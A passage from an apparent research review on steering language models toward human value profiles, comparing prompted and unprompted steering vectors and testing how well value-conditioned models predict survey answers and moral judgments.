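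The model with only two numbers per token shows how to separate what the vectors share from what is unique to each. Suppose the unprompted vector **u** is (3, −1) and the prompted vector **p** is (3, 1). Both have a 3 in the first position, so their shared part is (3, 0). They differ only in the second position, so the unique part is (0, −1) for **u** and (0, 1) for **p**. In a real model, a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the axis along which both vectors extend furthest, and the axis at right angles to it on which they differ.

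To test what each vector can do without the other, Han and colleagues used a second calculation. It removes from one vector everything that points along the other:

$$\mathbf p_{\perp}=\mathbf p-\frac{\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf u}{\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf u}\,\mathbf u$$

In the example, **p**·**u** is 8 and **u**·**u** is 10, so removing **u** from **p** means subtracting 0.8 times **u**, which leaves (0.6, 1.8). This remainder is at right angles to **u** and 60 percent as long as **p**. Removing **p** from **u** leaves (0.6, −1.8), which is also 60 percent of the original length, because the fraction lost depends only on the angle between the vectors. If one remainder steers a model much better than the other, the reason can't be that the weaker one lost a larger share of its original vector. Both remainders still have a component of 0.6 along the shared axis, so neither is purely the unique part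 of its vector.

### What the vectors share

For each value, the prompted and unprompted vectors had a positive cosine similarity. Removing the unprompted vector shortened the prompted one by 32 to 73 percent. This overlap is too large to be due to chance, because two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

Han and colleagues then checked whether the shared parts of the ten values are arranged like the value circle. They projected the ten shared axes onto a flat map, which preserved 72.5 percent of the variance on Qwen2.5-7B. Then they rotated and scaled the map to fit the theoretical circle, much as Rozen and colleagues did with questionnaire answers. The table gives the fit, where 1 is perfect, together with the fit of random directions:

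| Model | Four higher-order groups | Random directions | Ten values | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

The four higher-order groups are easy to fit to a circle, so even random directions score above 0.5. The shared axes score higher on all three models, but the lead is clear only on Qwen2.5-7B. For the ten separate values, the shared axes hardly beat random directions on the other two models, although they beat shuffled value labels on all three. The shared axes therefore recover the broad opposition between groups of values better than the exact order around the circle. The axes on which the vectors differ did not show the circle at all, which suggests that the meaning of a value lies mainly in the part the vectors share.

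Han and colleagues found further evidence in the model's neurons, which are single units in a layer that each add a fixed direction to the residual stream when active. They grouped the neurons by whether this direction lay close to the shared axis or to one of the unique parts. Shared neurons were the largest group at every threshold they tried. On Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying them raised English PVQ scores by 1.28 points, compared with 0.66 for neurons unique to prompting and 0.03 for neurons unique to unprompted answers. However, an automated method found a recognizable value-related meaning in only 5 to 9 percent of the selected neurons. Many of the others responded to things like proper names or technical terms.

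### What remains without the overlap

The next table shows how much each vector raised the target value on the English PVQ, averaged over the ten values. The steering strength was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 for the other models.

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.22 | +0.80 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.73 | +0.65 |
| Unprompted, with the prompted vector removed | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.27 |
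| Prompted, with the unprompted vector removed | +1.31 | +1.10 | +0.59 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the prompted vector kept about half of its effect after the subtraction, while the unprompted vector kept about an eighth. The vectors came from English answers, but Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged results over questionnaires in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. There, what remained of the prompted vector raised scores by 1.62 points, and what remained of the unprompted vector raised them by 0.47.

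The prompted vector therefore contains almost everything that lets the unprompted vector raise questionnaire scores, plus something more that raises them. This extra part may matter mainly for questionnaires, since the two remainders had nearly equal effects when Qwen2.5-7B answered in free text (+0.57 and +0.52 on a ten-point scale).

### Varied wording and value words

Steering with the unprompted vector produced slightly more varied text than steering with the prompted one. In answers to a set of dilemmas, 65.4 percent of three-word sequences were distinct with the unprompted vector, compared with 61.9 percent with the prompted vector. The remainders differed much more, at 71.3 percent for the unprompted vector and 34.3 percent for the prompted one. Answers without steering were also more varied when there was no value prompt (79.2 percent distinct) than when there was one (75.9 percent).

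The vectors also promote different words, as shown by multiplying each vector by the matrix that turns the model's activations into word scores. For achievement, the prompted vector promotes "success", "excellence" and "goals", while the unprompted vector promotes "data", "development" and "work". For security, the prompted vector's top words include "safety", "security" and "safeguard".

One possible explanation is that the prompt names the value and the model repeats the prompt's words. To test this, Han and colleagues wrote prompts that describe only behavior. The achievement prompt describes someone who seeks out difficult tasks and feels most satisfied when others recognize the results. The table compares vectors from the three kinds of answer on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows how widely each vector's effect spreads over the vocabulary, and higher numbers mean a wider spread.

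| Source of the vector | Distinct three-word sequences | Spread over the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | 63.7% | 0.313 |
| Prompt that names the value | 53.1% | 0.141 |
| Prompt that describes behavior | 62.6% | 0.159 |

Han and colleagues conclude that a narrow vocabulary is a fundamental property of steering by instruction, because the behavior prompts still scored lower on most measures. The spread over the vocabulary supports this conclusion. But the behavior prompts removed about 90% of the gap in distinct sequences, so naming the value probably caused much of the repetition in the answers themselves. Someone who wants natural wording from a prompted model can describe what a person with the value does without naming the value.

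Jiang and colleagues found inflated ratings, so value words may also lead an LLM judge to overrate prompted answers compared with unprompted ones.

### A component common to the prompted vectors

Prompting a model with a value seems to add something that has little to do with that particular value. Han and colleagues computed the difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors for each of the ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. The average direction accounted for 48 to 68 percent of the variation in the differences. If a prompt only strengthened the value it names, the difference should point in a different direction for each value.

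They interpret this common component as compliance with the system prompt. This fits how they built the prompted vector, which separates answers that followed the instruction from answers that did not. A comparison with a direction for altruism, which other researchers had extracted using persona prompts, also supports this interpretation. The prompted power vector had a cosine of 0.23 with the altruism direction, and the unprompted power vector only 0.03. Power and altruism are hardly similar values, so the larger overlap may arise because both the prompted power vector and the altruism direction were extracted using prompts.

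To see whether the component works beyond values, Han and colleagues steered models along it in two other tasks. One was translation with an instruction about the gender of a person in the sentence. The other was a set of simple instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or using a certain format. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed without steering and at a strength of 8:

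| Task | Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in translation | Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 45 |
| Gender in translation | Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 52 |
| Checkable instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 30.4 |
| Checkable instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.3 | 14.6 |
| Checkable instructions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.9 | 9.6 |

Steering along the common component also weakened the models' refusals.

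The mixed results make "compliance" a plausible but uncertain name. Han and colleagues suggest that steering can bring out abilities a model already has but can't create new ones. This doesn't explain why steering reduced the share of punctuation instructions Llama followed from 82 to 38 percent. Steering this strong may have damaged the model's answers.

Part of the common direction may also come from the unprompted vectors. Each difference is the prompted vector minus the unprompted one, so anything the unprompted vectors share appears in all ten differences with its sign reversed. The top words for the unprompted remainder include "specific" for six of the ten values, and words such as "use", "various" and "common" also recur. These words are typical of informational writing, so the common direction may point partly away from such writing as well as toward obedience.

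### How much of a prompt's effect fits in one vector?

A value vector describes only part of what a prompt does inside a model. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations token by token on the same answer, with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A vector averaged over all tokens and added equally to each one does not reproduce this pattern. The paper also trained a steering method that imitates a prompt by adjusting its strength for each token, and it worked better than existing steering methods.

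Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, studied empathy in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They extracted directions for three features of supportive replies: acknowledging emotions, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions. Persona prompts changed the scores for these features considerably, but the three directions captured only about 3 percent of the resulting change in activations, measured by its squared size. Three random directions in a space of this size would be expected to capture less than 0.1 percent. Much of the remaining change may concern other aspects of the persona. Even so, a prompt can change a trait without moving the activations far along the directions that researchers have found for it.

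The text used to extract a vector also affects the result. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports cosine similarities below 0.5 between vectors for the same persona extracted from descriptions, dialogues and narration. Some of the difference between prompted and unprompted value vectors may likewise come from the texts used to extract them rather than from separate mechanisms in the model. Comparing two unprompted vectors extracted from different sets of queries would show how much difference to expect from the texts alone.

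### Consequences for a chosen profile

The evidence suggests that a prompted profile comes partly from the model's own representation of the values and partly from following an instruction. That representation may help explain how a model that Rozen and colleagues anchored on one value could adjust the other eighteen. The effect of following the instruction may disappear when the instruction is removed, which is a reason not to treat a prompted model's questionnaire scores as a measure of its dispositions. For steering, the prompted vector is better for moving questionnaire ratings, and the unprompted vector is better when natural and varied wording matters more.

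The comparison is weaker evidence about values deliberately trained into a model. "Intrinsic" means that the system prompt was empty, so the unprompted vectors reflect whatever the models learned from their ordinary training. Han and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on a target profile. Kang and colleagues' value injection or Poole and Jahanbakhsh's DPO adapters might strengthen the shared part, or the component associated with compliance, or something else. Extracting unprompted vectors from the same model before and after such training would help show which.

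Each system prompt also prioritized only one value, so the experiments don't show how a model represents a ranking of ten or nineteen values. The main results come from three open models released in 2024, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues ran some of their tests on four more open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On the smallest of the three main models, the prompted vector was no stronger than the unprompted one, so their relative strength may depend on model size.

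## How well do steered models predict human opinions and behavior?

People's values only partly determine their opinions and behavior, so a model can express its target profile perfectly and still predict people poorly. The strength of the link between values and an opinion or behavior limits how well any model can predict it from a value profile alone.

### How strongly values predict behavior in people

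The link is much stronger for some values than for others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, related the ten basic values to common, recurrent behaviors that express them:

| Relation to matching behavior | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

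They suggest that social norms hide part of the relation between values and behavior. For instance, most people will help a sick friend whether or not they value benevolence highly, so their benevolence score does little to predict whether they will help. The review chapter *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values* similarly describes a moderate association between values and self-reported behavior, especially when people face few social and environmental constraints.

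*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) describes the relations found in earlier research as "usually weak to moderate". By a common convention, this means correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, predicting a behavior from a value lowers the average squared error by only 9 percent compared with predicting the average for everybody. Several values together can predict behavior better than one value alone, but a model given only a person's value profile can't be more accurate than the best possible statistical prediction from those scores.

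Lee and colleagues also found that the relation between a value and behavior strengthens as the value becomes more important to a person. This held even for behavior under strong constraints, such as how much people spend on clothing and footwear. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (2024) reports a similar pattern for later behavior, including a link between charitable donations and the values of tradition and universalism. The highest-ranked values in a profile should therefore be more useful for prediction than the lowest-ranked ones.

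### Predicting survey answers

Kang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned LLaMA-7B models on 123 questions from the European Social Survey, leaving out the value questionnaire. Each model answered for the group whose profile it had learned, and Kang and colleagues compared its answers with the group's real ones. They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, so that a question with eleven options would not outweigh a yes-or-no question. The table shows the NMSE for each topic, with the number of questions in parentheses:

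| Model | Media and social trust (5) | Well-being (39) | Politics (34) | Understanding of democracy (45) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, short prompt | 0.197 | 0.148 | 0.384 | 0.153 | 0.221 |
| LLaMA-7B, long prompt | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.281 | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, long prompt | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.106 | 0.216 | 0.169 |
| Fine-tuned, argument generation only | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.174 |
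| Fine-tuned, question answering only | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.052 | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned, both tasks | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.099 |

The full method had a lower average error than any prompt, and its advantage over the long prompt was statistically significant on trust, well-being and politics. But on understanding of democracy, the long prompt had about half the error of the full method. An NMSE of 0.099 is also large in absolute terms and corresponds to a typical gap of about three points on a 0–10 scale.

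Training on arguments helped on the value questionnaire but did not lower the average error here. The average gives each topic equal weight, so the five questions about trust count as much as the 45 about democracy. If every question counted equally, the error would be about 0.111 for the full method and 0.102 for question answering alone, compared with 0.144 for the long prompt.

ChatGPT had the lowest error on politics, but it refused to answer 29.7 percent of the political questions. Kang and colleagues left the refusals out of its score and believe this made its error look lower. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also refused 28.1 percent of the well-being questions and did worse than the fine-tuned models on that topic.

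The appendix shows that the prompted baseline's error varied widely with the prompt. Kang and colleagues added sample answers to LLaMA's prompt and asked it to reason before answering. With one sample, its error on politics was 0.769, meaning it typically missed by almost nine tenths of the scale. With five samples, the error fell to 0.084, well below the full method's 0.139. The large error with one sample probably means that the model misused the answer format, so practice with the format may again explain part of fine-tuning's advantage. Other versions of this prompt also beat the full method on well-being (0.040) and democracy (0.056). But no single version beat it on average, and a researcher would not know in advance which version to use for each topic.

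Another concern is that the targets' high and low scores may be swapped, as the printed profiles suggest. If they are, the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting must come from something other than accurate information about the group's values.

### A behavior test without observed behavior

Kang and colleagues tested behavior with VALUENET, a dataset of short everyday scenarios, each labeled as positive toward, negative toward or unrelated to one Schwartz value. They drew 25 positive and 25 negative scenarios for each of the ten values, 500 in total, and asked the model whether it would behave the same way. They counted how often its answer fit the value, either by agreeing with a positive scenario or by disagreeing with a negative one.

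The correct result is the target score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the example profile, tradition scores 4.2, which becomes 0.64, so the model should side with tradition in 32 of the 50 scenarios. The test includes no human answers to the scenarios and no observations of human behavior.

The full method's average error was 0.071, compared with 0.073 for LLaMA with the long prompt and 0.127 for ChatGPT. Its improvement over the long prompt was significant only for achievement and self-direction, and the prompt did slightly better on four of the other values.

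A model could get a similar error without reading the scenarios. If it agreed with all of them, it would side with each value in exactly half the cases and score 0.5 every time. Its error would be 0.033 for the profile with tradition at 4.2 and 0.083 for the profile with power at 5.0. The average, 0.058, is lower than the full method's error, though two profiles can't represent all 128.

The test can show whether a profile carries over from rating descriptions of people to judging concrete situations, but not whether the model predicts what people do. It is based on the assumption that a benevolence score of 0.2 means acting benevolently in a fifth of the situations, which contradicts Bardi and Schwartz's finding that benevolence is only marginally related to people's behavior. A model that predicted real people well might therefore fail the test. One scenario also counts not wanting one's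 children to eat candy for breakfast as an expression of tradition, though parents with quite different values presumably wouldn't want that either.

### The missing baselines

All the baselines in the opinion test are prompted language models, so the test can't show whether a language model is needed. The simplest alternative is to predict the whole population's average answer for every group. If group averages typically differ from the population average by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, this method's NMSE is 0.01, a tenth of the fine-tuned models' error. Kang and colleagues don't report how large these differences are, but the method would do worse than the models only if they typically exceeded three points.

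A second alternative is an ordinary regression from the ten values to each answer. For a question *q*, it predicts

$$\hat{y}_q = a_q + \sum_{z=1}^{10} b_{qz}\,v_z$$

where *v<sub>z</sub>* is the score for value *z*. The numbers *a<sub>q</sub>* and *b<sub>qz</sub>* are chosen to fit people who have answered both the value questionnaire and question *q*. The European Social Survey contains both for the same respondents, so Kang and colleagues had the data for this comparison.

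A language model has an advantage over regression because it can answer a question that nobody has been asked yet. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested this advantage on two surveys about automated vehicles by comparing three language models with simple baselines that also work on new questions. The baselines predicted a person's answer to a new question from their answers to questions with similar meanings, using only a numerical measure of similarity between sentences. The language models generally did better, but on one survey the baselines matched them when about 20 percent of the human answers were known.

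Comparisons with trained statistical models have had mixed results. *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted survey answers slightly better than language models when the forests were trained on larger datasets. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miranda and Balbi predicted the overall distribution of opinion in the United States better than random forests did when they put people's value positions into the prompt. A language model had chosen the relevant value questions for each task, so their study did not test how well a fixed profile such as Schwartz's would work.

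### Value personas for whole countries

Abels and colleagues tested whether values predict a country's opinions better than demographics do. They based their personas on the ten World Values Survey items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, not on Schwartz's theory. The map places countries along two dimensions, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values.

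Each persona consists of ten sentences beginning with "You", one for each of a real respondent's answers to the ten items. A language model writes the sentences beforehand, one for each possible answer. It is instructed to guard against unwanted inferences, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality, for example, doesn't make the persona conservative about everything. Sentences written without this precaution gave less accurate predictions.

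The model then answers a different survey question as this persona. Abels and colleagues record the probability it assigns to each option and average these probabilities over many personas from the same country. They compare the results with those from three other prompts, which ask for the answer of a typical human, a typical person from the country, or a person with a respondent's demographic characteristics. The test covers ten countries, 35 questions and twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and open models with as few as 4 billion parameters.

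The table shows the average gap between predicted and real national averages, as a share of the answer scale. Unlike NMSE, this measure does not square the gaps.

| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Typical person from the country | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.174 | 0.170 |
| Demographic persona | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
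| Value persona | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

Predictions made with value personas differed from the national average by about one point on a 1-to-10 scale. They were more accurate than predictions made with demographic personas for all twelve models, and the improvement was largest in countries that models otherwise predict badly. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference, which suggests that the values already contained much of what the model would infer from nationality. Describing the survey answers in sentences worked much better than giving the model the raw answers as examples.

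The improvement does not come from abstract values alone, because a persona may include the respondent's view of homosexuality while the test asks a closely related moral question, whether divorce is justifiable. Some items also made predictions worse in particular countries. For example, the item on postmaterialism (putting self-expression ahead of economic and physical security) improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Here too, the baselines are all prompts. A regression that predicts answers to the 35 test questions from the ten items would show how much the language model adds.

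### What calibration corrects

Even with value personas, the models' answers varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the options, but it usually pulls the average toward the middle of the scale as well. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor that restores the original average. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for option *k* and *r<sub>k</sub>* is the option's number, the corrected probability is

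$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

A higher temperature *T* gives more spread, and β is set so that the average answer stays the same. Here is an invented example with five options and a temperature of 2, in rounded percentages:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 4 | 90 | 4 | 3.95 |
| Higher temperature only | 6 | 6 | 13 | 61 | 13 | 3.68 |
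| With the correction | 2 | 3 | 10 | 65 | 19 | 3.95 |

Abels and colleagues set the temperature for each question by fitting it to people's answers to all the other questions. This brought the model's answer distributions much closer to the human ones. The method keeps the average fixed, so it can't correct a wrong one. If a model overestimates a country's trust in the police, it will still do so after calibration, even though the spread of answers will be more realistic.

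### Groups and individuals

Abels and colleagues warn that accurate predictions for a population don't imply accurate predictions for individuals. If a model gives a single answer ŷ for everyone in a group of *N* people, its average squared error for the individuals is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y})^2=(\bar{y}-\hat{y})^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\bar{y})^2$$

where *ȳ* is the group's average answer. The first term is the error for the group, and the second is the disagreement within it. Suppose half of a group rates its trust in other people at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8. A model that answers 5 has no error for the group, but it misses every member by three points.

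In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographics of real survey respondents and had them predict each respondent's answers to ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey. The simplest baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey, the models at best tied with the table and did worse than a trained statistical model. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Neither giving partial credit for near misses nor using a larger model changed the result. The models did reproduce the overall distribution of answers reasonably well.

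The models also relied too heavily on demographics. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. A model can produce this difference by exaggerating the gap between liberals and conservatives, or by making all liberals answer alike and all conservatives answer alike, and there is evidence of both errors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the models inflated gaps between groups two- to fourfold. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 individual respondents. Their predictions varied much less than the respondents' answers but largely preserved the differences between socioeconomic groups.

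Value prompts could cause similar exaggeration. A model told that someone values tradition may base its answers on tradition even for questions where it hardly matters to real traditionalists. Abels and colleagues' personas were less accurate when built without a safeguard against broader inferences, which is a sign of this problem.

Predicting one person's opinions is difficult partly because background characteristics contain little information about them. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, position and recent changes at work, and had the models answer 68 questions about work for each employee. They tested 47 ordinary language models and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of text.

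The best ordinary model's simulated sample matched the human data about as well as that of a statistical model fitted to other respondents, scoring 0.813 against 0.824 on a combined measure of similarity. The statistical model had some advantage because the people it was fitted to were also in the human comparison sample. To test predictions for individuals, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked how much probability the fourteen decision models gave to each person's real answers. All fourteen did worse than a prediction based on the frequencies of other people's answers. Even a regression trained on the same eleven facts improved on those frequencies by only 1.0 percent, so a better model would have had little room to improve on them.

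Language models predict a person's survey answers better when they have richer information about that person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe a study in which Park and colleagues used language models to simulate 1,052 Americans. Models given interviews with these people predicted their survey answers almost as consistently as the people repeated their own answers later. Models given only demographics did worse. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also describe a study by Kim and Lee, who fine-tuned a model on past survey answers. The model filled in individuals' missing answers well but was less accurate on questions that had never been in the survey.

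*Aplaud* (2026) defines the task as predicting one person's answers to new questions from that person's answers to earlier ones. A Schwartz profile is a summary of such earlier answers, and it should contain more relevant information than age or job title but less than a long interview. None of these individual tests gave a model a Schwartz profile, so they don't measure how much one would help.

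Kang and colleagues say they studied only groups because individual-level datasets of Schwartz values were lacking, but they built those groups from individual respondents' profiles. A researcher could give a model one respondent's ten scores, have it predict that person's other answers, and compare its accuracy with that of the population average and a regression fitted to other respondents.

An application that infers a person's value profile from conversation, instead of using a questionnaire, would add another source of error. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model estimated participants' nineteen values from casual conversations. Its estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' questionnaire scores, and 64 percent were within one point of those scores on the six-point scale. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which,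 75 percent thought the questionnaire profile represented them better.

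## Does the profile hold outside questionnaires?

In a questionnaire, a model rates short statements that each describe one value fairly openly. Most uses of a profile demand more. The model has to choose what to bring up in free text, put one value ahead of another in a dilemma, and keep to its profile throughout a long conversation. In an environment such as a game, it has to take actions that affect what happens next. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuned models already matched their profiles less well on everyday scenarios than on the PVQ.

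### The same questions in ratings and free text

Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had steered models answer the PVQ both with ratings and in free text, and GPT-4o scored the free-text answers. The table shows the average shift in the target value for vectors extracted from prompted English answers. The percentages give each shift as a share of its scale's range, which is 5 points for ratings and 10 for free text.

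| Model | Steering strength | Shift in ratings | Shift in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | +2.44 (49%) | +1.12 (11%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | +1.73 (35%) | +0.45 (5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.02 (20%) | +0.88 (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | +0.65 (13%) | +0.56 (6%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | −0.30 (−6%) | +0.56 (6%) |

On Qwen2.5-7B, steering moved the questionnaire ratings more than four times as far as the free-text scores, relative to the length of the scale. This ratio probably overstates the difference, since Han and colleagues tuned the steering on PVQ ratings. The model also rates itself on the questionnaire, while GPT-4o scores the free text. If GPT-4o rarely uses the ends of its scale, the free-text shift will look small.

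The results depend on tuning, as the rows with a strength of 4 show. Doubling the strength on Llama reduced the shift in ratings but almost doubled the shift in free text. On the smallest model, the higher strength moved the ratings in the wrong direction but still moved the free text in the right one. A researcher who tunes a method on a questionnaire may therefore choose a poor setting for free text. But even the largest free-text shift in the table was only about a tenth of the scale, and the model was still answering questions taken from the questionnaire.

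### What human readers notice

GPT-4o's scores also don't show whether people would see any difference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this for their selective prompt, which names the user's two most important relevant values and what the user ranks lower. They asked 51 people to read ten pieces of advice each, five from the base model and five written with the prompt. The readers rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly each piece expressed six values, three that the scenario involved and three that it did not. The 510 evaluations covered 95 scenarios.

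| Values | Base model | Selective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The two target values | 4.44 | 4.62 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

The prompt raised the target values and did not change the others. The increase was statistically significant (p = .031) but was only about 4 percent of the scale.

When an LLM judge scored the responses in the main experiment, the same change of prompt had produced a much more impressive improvement, raising the rank correlation between profile and response from 0.131 to 0.372. Both results can be correct, because the rank correlation can rise through changes in emphasis that few readers would notice. Suppose a response scores 4.5 for one value and 4.4 for another, and the user cares more about the second. Raising the second score by 0.2 reverses the order, so the correlation for these two values goes from −1 to 1.

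The readers' and the LLM judge's ratings of the same responses correlated at 0.48, so each accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in the other. Some of this agreement is probably easy to achieve, because half of the rated values had nothing to do with the scenario. A judge that agrees with readers this much can still be useful for comparing methods over thousands of responses, but it is a poor guide to how strongly a reader will experience the difference. The same caution applies to other experiments in which only a language model scored the text.

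Jin and colleagues' raters did notice some effects of steering with ConVA, but they judged which of two options an answer favored, which is easier to see than the strength of a value in a piece of advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's readers saw only prompted advice, so their study can't show whether the larger shifts the judge found with DPO or activation steering would be more visible.

### Training on nothing but survey ratings

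A stricter test is to train a model only on questionnaire answers and then give it a different kind of task. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* does this with three open models (Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B).

The training data start from 594 first-person statements that each express one of the ten basic values. One achievement statement is about setting high standards and working hard to meet them. The researchers combined the statements with differently worded instructions to produce 16,000 survey questions, each answered with a rating from 1 to 6. To lower a value, they changed the ratings for its statements to 1 and kept the original model's ratings for the other nine values. They then trained a LoRA adapter to give these numbers, so the training answers contain no arguments, advice or decisions.

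The researchers also trained a control adapter on the same questions with all ratings unchanged. Unlike the baselines in Kang and colleagues' experiment, this control had the same training on the format as the other adapter, so a difference between the two should come from the changed ratings.

On statements that were not in the training data, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 points on Falcon3, 2.4 on Llama and 2.6 on Qwen3, or about half the scale. The main exception was hedonism, which fell by at most 0.6 points on any model and did not fall on Falcon3. Ratings for non-target values moved by an average of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

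### From ratings to moral judgments

The main transfer test uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A reader who cares strongly about security would probably find the refusal reasonable, while one who cares little about it might put the friend's need first.

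GPT-4o chose the central value for each post and predicted the verdict of a person who ranks that value high and of one who ranks it low. Two people checked 290 of these annotations and found them mostly reasonable, giving average scores of 4.1 out of 5 for the choice of value and 4.4 for the predicted verdicts.

The model's possible verdicts were "at fault", "not at fault" and "neutral". The researchers didn't have it write a judgment. They calculated the probability of each verdict and compared the adapter that lowers the value with the control:

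$$\text{Gain}=\sum_{y} w_y\left(p_y^{\text{lowered}}-p_y^{\text{control}}\right)$$

The weight *w* is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who ranks the value low, −1 for the verdict expected from someone who ranks it high, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. If training on low security raises the probability of "at fault" in the loan example from 20 to 30 percent and lowers "not at fault" from 70 to 60 percent, the gain is 10 + 10 = 20 percent. A gain of 20 percent can therefore come from moving only 10 percentage points from one verdict to its opposite.

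| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 500 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | 243 | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

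Five of the seven values transferred on all three models, with statistically significant gains. This is good evidence that training on numbers alone can change how a model judges a described situation. Power transferred only on Llama, and conformity did not transfer on any model. The other three Schwartz values had between 13 and 31 posts each, too few for a firm conclusion.

The effect is much smaller than on the survey. If all the probability moved directly between opposite verdicts, the average gains would correspond to shifts of about 3, 5 and 9 percentage points, compared with a drop of half the scale in the ratings. A smaller effect is expected, since a verdict usually depends on several values and on the facts of the case. Security also raises Qwen3's average gain considerably, which would be about 9.5 without it.

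Because the remaining verdict has a weight of 0.5, a model can get a positive gain just by becoming more neutral. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with a weight of 0. The averages hardly changed, but Falcon3's gain for universalism fell from 3.6 to 0.9 and was no longer significant.

Raising values worked less well than lowering them. When the researchers set the target ratings to 6 instead of 1, the average shifts in the intended direction were only 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1 on the three models. They note that most ratings were already high, leaving little room to raise them. This limits the method's use for setting a full profile, which usually requires raising some values.

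Training on ratings did better than the alternatives the researchers built from the same statements. Average gains ranged from −3.6 to 1.1 for DPO and from −0.8 to 1.2 for activation steering. The gains from steering may be small partly because the researchers added the vector only from the last position of the prompt onward. The verdict is a short label, so the vector affected few tokens. Han and colleagues added theirs at every token.

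### Why conformity failed

The conformity adapters changed survey ratings as intended, but this did not guarantee a change in judgment. On Qwen3, conformity ratings fell by 3.1 points, more than the model's average for all values, yet its verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction.

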